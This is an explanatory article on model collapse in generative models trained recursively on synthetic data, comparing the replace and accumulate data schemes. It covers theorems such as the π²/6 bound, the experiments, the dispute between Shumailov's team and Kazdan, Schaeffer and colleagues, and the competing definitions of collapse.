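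The second experiment used GeoDiff, a diffusion model that learns to turn random noise, step by step, into three-dimensional shapes of drug-like molecules. The experiment started with 40,000 molecular shapes and ran for eight generations. Under accumulate, the test loss stayed roughly level. Under replace, it jumped at the first generation trained on synthetic data and then rose little further. This is a marked deterioration, but the loss does not appear to grow without bound, so it counts as collapse only in the looser sense.

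The team also trained variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a short code and rebuild it, on CelebA, a collection of 200,000 photographs of faces. When new synthetic data replaced the old data, the models ended up generating essentially a single face. When the data accumulated, the faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories disappeared. The model could still rebuild a photograph of someone in glasses, so it had kept the ability but used it less. Its test loss kept rising, though much more slowly than when data were replaced. Gerstgrasser and colleagues write that accumulating data "significantly slows" collapse here, which is weaker than the paper's general claim that accumulating avoids it. They also mention an earlier study by Gonzalo Martínez and colleagues, in which a different image model trained on a much smaller dataset deteriorated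 fast even though data accumulated, but they do not explain the discrepancy.

Results from a few generations can't show whether the loss will level off at a high value or keep rising slowly. In the regression, the multipliers at generation 4 are 1.42 for accumulate and 2.08 for the intermediate scheme, and a reader couldn't tell from those two numbers that only the first sequence has a limit. The experiments do show convincingly that keeping old data is much better than discarding them, but the claim that the damage stays bounded rests mainly on the theorem.

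The models were also tiny by the standards of 2024. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written TinyStories, so the "real" stories were themselves synthetic. The comparison between the two schemes is still fair, since both start from the same stories, but the test doesn't show how well rare facts or unusual styles in human writing survive. The team left other cases for later work, including new real data at each generation, human filtering, and text generated without randomness.

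### Dey and Donoho on the π²/6 bound

Some commentators doubted that a theorem about linear regression would hold for other models. Dey and Donoho (2024) answered with a much more general theorem in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*. They call the replace scheme "discard" and the accumulate scheme "augment".

The theorem covers models in which the label follows a distribution from the exponential family, which includes the normal, binomial, Poisson and gamma distributions, and depends on the inputs through a weighted sum. Linear and logistic regression are the familiar cases. It makes several assumptions:

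- The real data come from a model of this kind, so the fitted model has the right form.
- The inputs come from a known distribution that stays the same in every generation.
- With enough data, the estimation error behaves like an average of small independent contributions, one from each example. Least squares, logistic regression and the sample median all qualify under standard conditions.
- The number of generations is fixed while the number of examples in each one grows towards infinity.

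Under these conditions, the variance of the estimates after G generations is G times the original under replace and 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/G² times the original under accumulate. The same multipliers apply to the expected Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the fitted distribution is from the true one, and therefore to the part of the cross-entropy loss that a better model could remove. Dey and Donoho also express the bound as statistical efficiency. Under accumulate, a model of any generation is at least as accurate as one trained on 6/π², or about 61%, of the original real data. If there were 1,000 real examples to start with, that would be about 608 of them. Under replace, the fraction after G generations is 1/G, so a model at generation 100 would be as accurate as one trained on 10 of those examples.

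When the datasets are large, every fitted model is close to the truth, so its synthetic data are statistically close to real data. Dey and Donoho can therefore avoid tracking how each generation's data depend on all the earlier ones. They first work out how the estimates would behave if all the data were real, a standard calculation, and then correct for the small difference with a tool that the statistician Lucien Le Cam developed around 1960. In the limit, the problem reduces to a sequence of normally distributed variables, in which each generation's data are shifted by the previous generation's error. This limit doesn't depend on the details of the original model, so logistic regression has the same multipliers as linear regression. Researchers can also simulate the limit to compare other ways of weighting old and new data before training any models.

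Dey and Donoho's experiments are modest. They ran logistic regression for 50 generations on four small datasets, three medical and one about Titanic passengers. The loss barely rose when old data were kept and rose far more when they were replaced. They also classified CIFAR-10 photos using features from four pretrained networks, and the loss rose in both cases, but more slowly when old data were kept. The fitting took so much computation that they stopped it early, so these results don't test the bound exactly.

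The theorem is narrower than the word "universality" may suggest. Vu and colleagues write in passing that the bound is claimed "for all models", although their own theory applies it only to generalised linear models that meet the conditions. Dey and Donoho point out that most modern networks have a layer of this type at the top, but they treat the features feeding into that layer as given. The theorem therefore doesn't cover language models trained from scratch in every generation, because these learn new features each time.

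The order of the limits also matters. The theorem fixes the number of generations, G, so the real share of the data never falls below 1/G, and the result doesn't show how many examples are enough as that share approaches zero. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) answered this question for maximum likelihood estimation, which picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable. For sufficiently smooth models, they proved that the error stays small, with high probability, even as the real share vanishes. The number of examples per generation needs to grow only like a power of the logarithm of the number of generations. One of their conditions is that every small change in the parameters noticeably alters the distribution. They think neural networks mostly meet their assumptions, at least approximately, but this condition is doubtful for large networks, where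 many different parameter settings give the same output.

Barzilai and Shamir also proved that accumulating data does not always prevent collapse. For any sample size, they constructed a family of distributions for which the first model is excellent but the second fails with a fixed probability, even though all the real data are still in the training set. These families are artificial, but maximum likelihood works well on them as long as the data are real.

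### Donoho's part in the work

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* lists its first four authors, Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer, Apratim Dey and Rafael Rafailov, as equal authors, and four others as equal contributors. Donoho has neither designation and is listed second to last, before Sanmi Koyejo, so it would be wrong to call the paper his.

Donoho's own view is clearer from "Widespread Panic over Model Collapse", a talk he gave at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School in April 2024, the month the paper came out. According to the abstract in the Wharton Department of Statistics and Data Science's *Lawrence D. Brown Distinguished Lectures* (2024), machine learning papers had become prominent by promoting a story of degeneration, based on experiments and "some very basic theoretical argumentation", while mathematical scientists who looked at the same setting had reached "a more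 balanced view". "Is Model Collapse Inevitable?" is politer, and describes the work of Dohmatob and colleagues as pioneering.

The abstract describes joint work with Dey, then in Stanford's statistics department, and "a CS team at Stanford". Dey was also Donoho's only co-author on the universality paper. This suggests that Donoho contributed mainly to the statistical theory and that the computer scientists ran the large experiments, but neither the author list nor the abstract specifies who did what.

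## "Collapse or Thrive?" and the dispute with Shumailov and others

The best-known warning about model collapse appeared in *Nature* in July 2024, a year after the preprint that introduced the term. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) argued that "indiscriminate use of model-generated content in training" causes irreversible defects in later models. Three months later, in *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), including Donoho as sixth of seven authors, reran three of that paper's settings but kept the old data, and the models mostly held up. The two sets of results are compatible, so most of the dispute is over which better reflects how future models will be trained and what counts as "collapse".

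### The case for collapse

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish two stages of model collapse. In early collapse, a model starts to lose the rare cases in the tails of the distribution. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has far less variety. They name three causes: every dataset is a finite sample, a model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and the training procedure has biases.

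The first cause is enough to produce collapse. Suppose a word occurs once in a corpus, and a perfect model generates a new corpus of the same length, drawing each word at random with probability equal to its original frequency. There is about a 37% chance that the new corpus doesn't contain the word, and if the new corpus replaces the old one, the word is gone for good. For a word that occurred five times, the chance is below 1%. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, proved that the time until a word disappears is roughly proportional to the number of times it occurred in the original corpus. A bigger corpus therefore does little to preserve a fact that appears in it only twice.

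The *Nature* paper's main theorem concerns the normal (Gaussian) distribution. Each generation estimates a mean and a variance from a sample, then draws a new sample of the same size from the fitted distribution. With probability 1 the variance shrinks to zero, while the expected distance from the original distribution grows without bound. According to Suresh and colleagues, this collapse takes about as many generations as there are samples per generation. The general framework allows a dataset to mix original data, older data and new output, but the theorem assumes the replace scheme, which uses only the newest output.

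For the language experiment, the team took OPT-125M, a Meta model with 125 million parameters, and fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on a smaller dataset of Wikipedia articles. The model then read each block of 64 tokens and wrote the next 64, and the next generation trained on that output. The team measured perplexity, which is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model just as uncertain. Fine-tuning on the real articles had cut it from 115 to 34. When later generations trained without any original text, their perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue and red tails.

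The team generated this text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation. That probably sped up the decline, since Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw much faster deterioration in the replace setting when their sampling favoured likely words.

In a second set of runs, each generation's training data also included a random tenth of the original data, and performance fell only slightly. These runs made ten passes through the data instead of five, so the two sets are not strictly comparable. But the result supports Shumailov and colleagues' advice at the end of the paper to preserve access to the original data and keep collecting new human data. Shumailov told Gizmodo in July 2024 that models break down "due to indiscriminate training on synthetic data", which is a narrower claim than saying that any synthetic data will ruin a model.

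### Three settings rerun with accumulated data

Kazdan and colleagues began with the Gaussian loop and ran it for 100 generations, with 10 to 1,000 samples in each. The variance collapsed and the mean drifted when new samples replaced the old ones, but both stabilized when the samples accumulated.

For one-dimensional Gaussians they also proved where the variance settles. If the real variance is σ² and every generation contributes n samples, the expected variance under accumulate tends to

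σ² × sin(π/√n) / (π/√n).

The formula is Euler's value for an infinite product. New samples make up only 1/t of the data at generation t, and fitting to them multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/(nt²). These factors approach 1 quickly enough that their product is positive. With n = 10, π/√n is 0.993 and its sine is 0.838, so about 84% of the variance remains. With n = 100, about 98% does.

At n = 10, synthetic data cause less than half of the lost variance. The first factor, 0.9, comes from the first model, which saw only real data, and arises because the proof's variance formula divides by n instead of n − 1. The remaining factors reduce the variance from 90% to 84% of its original value.

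The expected squared error of the mean approaches the amount by which the variance has fallen below σ². With n = 10, this limit is 0.157σ², compared with an error of 0.1σ² for the first model. As n grows, the ratio of the limit to the first model's error approaches π²/6, the same ceiling as in the regression.

The second setting was kernel density estimation, which places a small bump on every data point and adds up the bumps. The program draws a synthetic point by picking an old point at random and adding noise as wide as the bump, so the synthetic data is blurrier than the data it came from. On four standard toy datasets, the loss on real data rose quickly under replace. Under accumulate it stayed fairly level, and in some runs it fell because the synthetic points filled gaps between the real ones.

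An appendix gives an exception to the claim that accumulating data prevents collapse. If the bumps keep a fixed width h, the loss still grows without bound when data accumulates, but very slowly. At generation t the new noise affects only 1/t of the data, so the total added variance is h²(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t). After 100 generations this is about 5h², compared with 100h² when each generation's data replaces the last. Practitioners usually narrow the bumps as the dataset grows, and at a standard rate of narrowing the added variance stays finite.

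In the third setting, the team fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on HelpSteer2, an Nvidia dataset of about 12,500 examples for teaching models to follow instructions. Under replace, every later generation trained on 12,500 synthetic examples, while under accumulate the training set grew to about 125,000 examples by the tenth generation. Over ten generations, the loss on real data rose under replace and stayed stable under accumulate.

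The largest of these models is more than 200 times the size of OPT-125M, which makes the result more relevant to practice. But the team didn't repeat the Wikipedia experiment. Fine-tuning also starts from a model already trained on a vast amount of text, so it is a less demanding test than training every generation from scratch.

### Accumulate-subsample

The accumulate scheme requires an unrealistic amount of computation, because the tenth generation must process ten times as much data as the first. Kazdan and colleagues therefore tested a scheme they call accumulate-subsample, which keeps the data from every generation but trains each new model on a random sample of fixed size. If that size is 12,500, the hundredth generation trains on only about 125 real examples.

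They tried the scheme in the three settings above, as well as in linear regression and in small language models trained on TinyStories. In all five, the loss ended up between those of accumulate and replace. The paper's abstract refers to "slow and gradual rather than explosive degradation", whereas the main text reports that losses typically level off. A curve that climbs and then flattens fits both descriptions, but an experiment of 100 generations or fewer can't rule out slow, unbounded growth. In 2025, *Position* acknowledged that there was still no proof for this scheme.

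The error is bounded in the simplest case, where the model estimates only a mean and already knows the variance. Each generation introduces two errors, one from drawing the training sample and one from generating new data. At generation t, they affect only one of the t batches in the pool, so their squares add up like 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, and the expected squared error levels off at about three times that of the first model. This agrees with the higher plateaus in the experiments, but it doesn't establish whether the error is also bounded for neural networks.

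### The amount and the share of real data

As synthetic data accumulate, the share of real data falls even though the amount doesn't. To find out whether the share or the amount matters more, Kazdan and colleagues generated 100,000 answers with a fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B and kept the 55,000 that were no longer than 512 tokens. They then fine-tuned the same kind of model on many mixtures of 128 to 12,000 real examples and up to about 40,000 synthetic ones.

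The amount of real data and its share of the training data both mattered. The amount alone explained 59% of the variation in test loss, and the share alone explained 34%. Each significantly improved a prediction based on the other.

The effect of synthetic data depended on how much real data the model had. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding about 1,024 synthetic ones reduced the loss. With more than 1,024 real examples, adding synthetic data almost always increased the loss. In that range, purely real datasets outperformed mixtures that contained ten times as many real examples.

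The benefit of synthetic data when real examples are scarce may be hard to reproduce in practice. The model that generated the synthetic answers seems to have been trained on the full HelpSteer2 dataset, so its answers could carry information from thousands of real examples that the new model had not seen. A developer with only 128 examples couldn't build such a generator. The harm when real examples are plentiful is the more practical finding, and it supports the critics of synthetic data.

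### Eight definitions of collapse

Rylan Schaeffer, Joshua Kazdan, Alvan Caleb Arulandu and Sanmi Koyejo argue in *Position* that much of the disagreement is verbal. Donoho is not an author, but three of the four also wrote "Collapse or Thrive?", so this is one side's account of the dispute. They examined 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, then applied all eight to the chain of regressions:

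| What counts as collapse | Accumulate | Replace |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophic rise in test loss | No | Yes |
| Any rise in test loss compared with real data alone | Yes | Yes |
| Test loss that grows without bound | No | Yes |
| Variance that shrinks towards zero | No | No |
| A change in how fast extra data reduce the loss | Yes | Yes |
| Whole groups of cases that vanish or merge | No | No |
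| Rare cases that vanish | No | No |
| Output that the real data do not support | No | No |

The table also shows a limit of the π²/6 theorem. In this regression, rare cases don't vanish even under replace, where everyone agrees that models get worse. The regression therefore can't show early collapse, so an upper bound on its loss isn't evidence that language models will keep rare facts.

Schaeffer and his co-authors accuse the Shumailov team of changing definitions within one paper. The team defined collapse as vanishing tails and a distorted distribution, but in the Gaussian theorem the expected distance diverges because the mean drifts away from its original value. In the Wikipedia experiment of the 2023 preprint, perplexity rose, fell back and settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. This is not collapse under a definition that requires unbounded loss, but the Shumailov team counted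 it as collapse because later models wrote text that the first model would never have produced.

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same graph because they define collapse differently. Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, trained a series of models to generate faces. Each generation learned from the full set of real photographs and a growing pool of synthetic ones. In the graph, the distance between generated and real images roughly doubled by the fifth generation and then appeared to level off. The team concluded that a fixed set of real data "only delays the inevitable degradation". Gerstgrasser and colleagues reprinted the graph and concluded that accumulating data avoids collapse.

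A graph of about six generations can't establish either conclusion, though both could be correct. Alemohammad and colleagues define their disorder, which they named after mad cow disease, as a distance that grows with each generation. In the accumulate regression, the loss grows with each generation but never exceeds a fixed upper bound. It therefore meets their definition without being collapse in the sense of unbounded loss.

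The same team also tested giving each generation fresh real data. With enough of it, quality and diversity stopped declining, and the result no longer depended on how good the first model was. Modest amounts of synthetic data even helped. The two sides of the dispute agree here, since Kazdan and colleagues think the most realistic future combines accumulating synthetic data with a continuing supply of new real data.

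### The critics' strongest replies

Avoiding unbounded loss is a low bar for developers, who buy more data because they expect better models. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, showed that synthetic data can take away that benefit. In their regression, a fixed share p of the training data is synthetic and follows a slightly wrong rule. When the dataset is large, the test loss is approximately

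σ²d/n + p²c²,

where σ² is the noise variance, d the number of weights, n the total number of examples and c² the size of the mismatch between the two rules. The first term shrinks as the dataset grows. The second doesn't, so the loss has a floor. Giving synthetic examples less weight doesn't solve the problem, because the best weight for them tends to zero as the dataset grows.

The paper's most striking claim is that 1% synthetic data can stop larger datasets from helping. That is true in the limit, but the floor can be very low. For example, if σ² = 1, d = 10 and c² = 1 (a mismatch the team classes as very low quality), the floor with 1% synthetic data is 0.0001, and the first term doesn't fall that far until the dataset has 100,000 examples. With 10% synthetic data, the floor is 0.01, which the first term reaches at 1,000 examples.

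The result also assumes that the mismatch stays the same as the amount of data grows. If the models producing the synthetic data improve over time, c² shrinks and the floor drops. The effect seen in language models is also milder than the one in the theorem. When Dohmatob and colleagues mixed GPT-2's stories into a collection of children's stories, the loss fell more slowly as the dataset grew. They expected it to level off eventually but hadn't seen that happen.

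This theory is consistent with the accumulate theorem. In the chain of regressions, the first synthetic labels come from a model fitted to T real examples, so their mismatch is about σ²d/T. As synthetic data accumulate, their share approaches 100%, and the formula gives a floor of σ²d/T, which is the first model's loss. The π²/6 bound keeps the actual loss close to that level. One team calls this collapse because the extra data have stopped helping, while the other says the models avoid collapse because the loss is bounded.

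A more serious objection is that average loss can hide a decline in diversity. Suppose rare cases make up 1% of a test set and the loss on them doubles from 3 to 6. The average rises by only 0.03, which is easy to miss. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw something similar when their face models stopped generating glasses. Shumailov's team had warned that rare events often concern marginalised groups, for whom this decline matters most.

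In *Position*, Schaeffer and his co-authors forecast that average loss will neither explode nor grow without bound, but they concede that models will lose some rare data and perhaps whole groups of cases. They don't know how much will be lost or how fast. They add that, to their knowledge, nobody had connected definitions of collapse based on diversity to assumptions about whether old data are kept. Early collapse, the first half of Shumailov's warning, therefore remains a concern. Barzilai and Shamir's counterexamples also show that accumulating data can't limit average loss for every kind of model.

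### Synthetic data in current training

The practical danger depends on how much unselected AI output enters training sets. In February 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company generated about 100 billion words a day, which *Position* equates to a thousandth of all the words humanity produces. That is about 36 trillion words a year, more than twice the number of tokens in Llama 3's training data. But it is only about 5% of the estimated quadrillion tokens of public text, and much of OpenAI's output presumably stays in private conversations. AI use has grown a great deal since then, so the figure is out of date.

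Image collections already contained AI output before the dispute began. Alemohammad and colleagues found pictures from several earlier generators in LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train Stable Diffusion. For text, the leading labs have an advantage over newcomers because they already hold large collections from before AI writing became common. Shumailov's team likewise expected a "first mover advantage".

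Developers also filter web data heavily before training on it. Kazdan and colleagues call their own experiments pessimistic because they ignored data quality. Filtering should remove much of the gibberish seen in the early demonstrations. It may do less to preserve diversity, because a filter that prefers typical, polished text can also discard unusual human writing. When Alemohammad and colleagues favoured high-quality output in their experiments with images of faces and digits, this preserved quality but made diversity fall faster.

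Some developers now use synthetic data by choice. *It's All Training* (September 2026) is subtitled "A Fully Synthetic Single-Stage Recipe for LLMs". A dataset with no real examples would be the worst case in the formula from Dohmatob and colleagues, but that formula describes synthetic data with a fixed error that nobody corrects. A developer who chooses the prompts, checks the answers and discards the failures adds information that the generator didn't have. Dohmatob's team noted in 2024 that such curation still lacked rigorous study.
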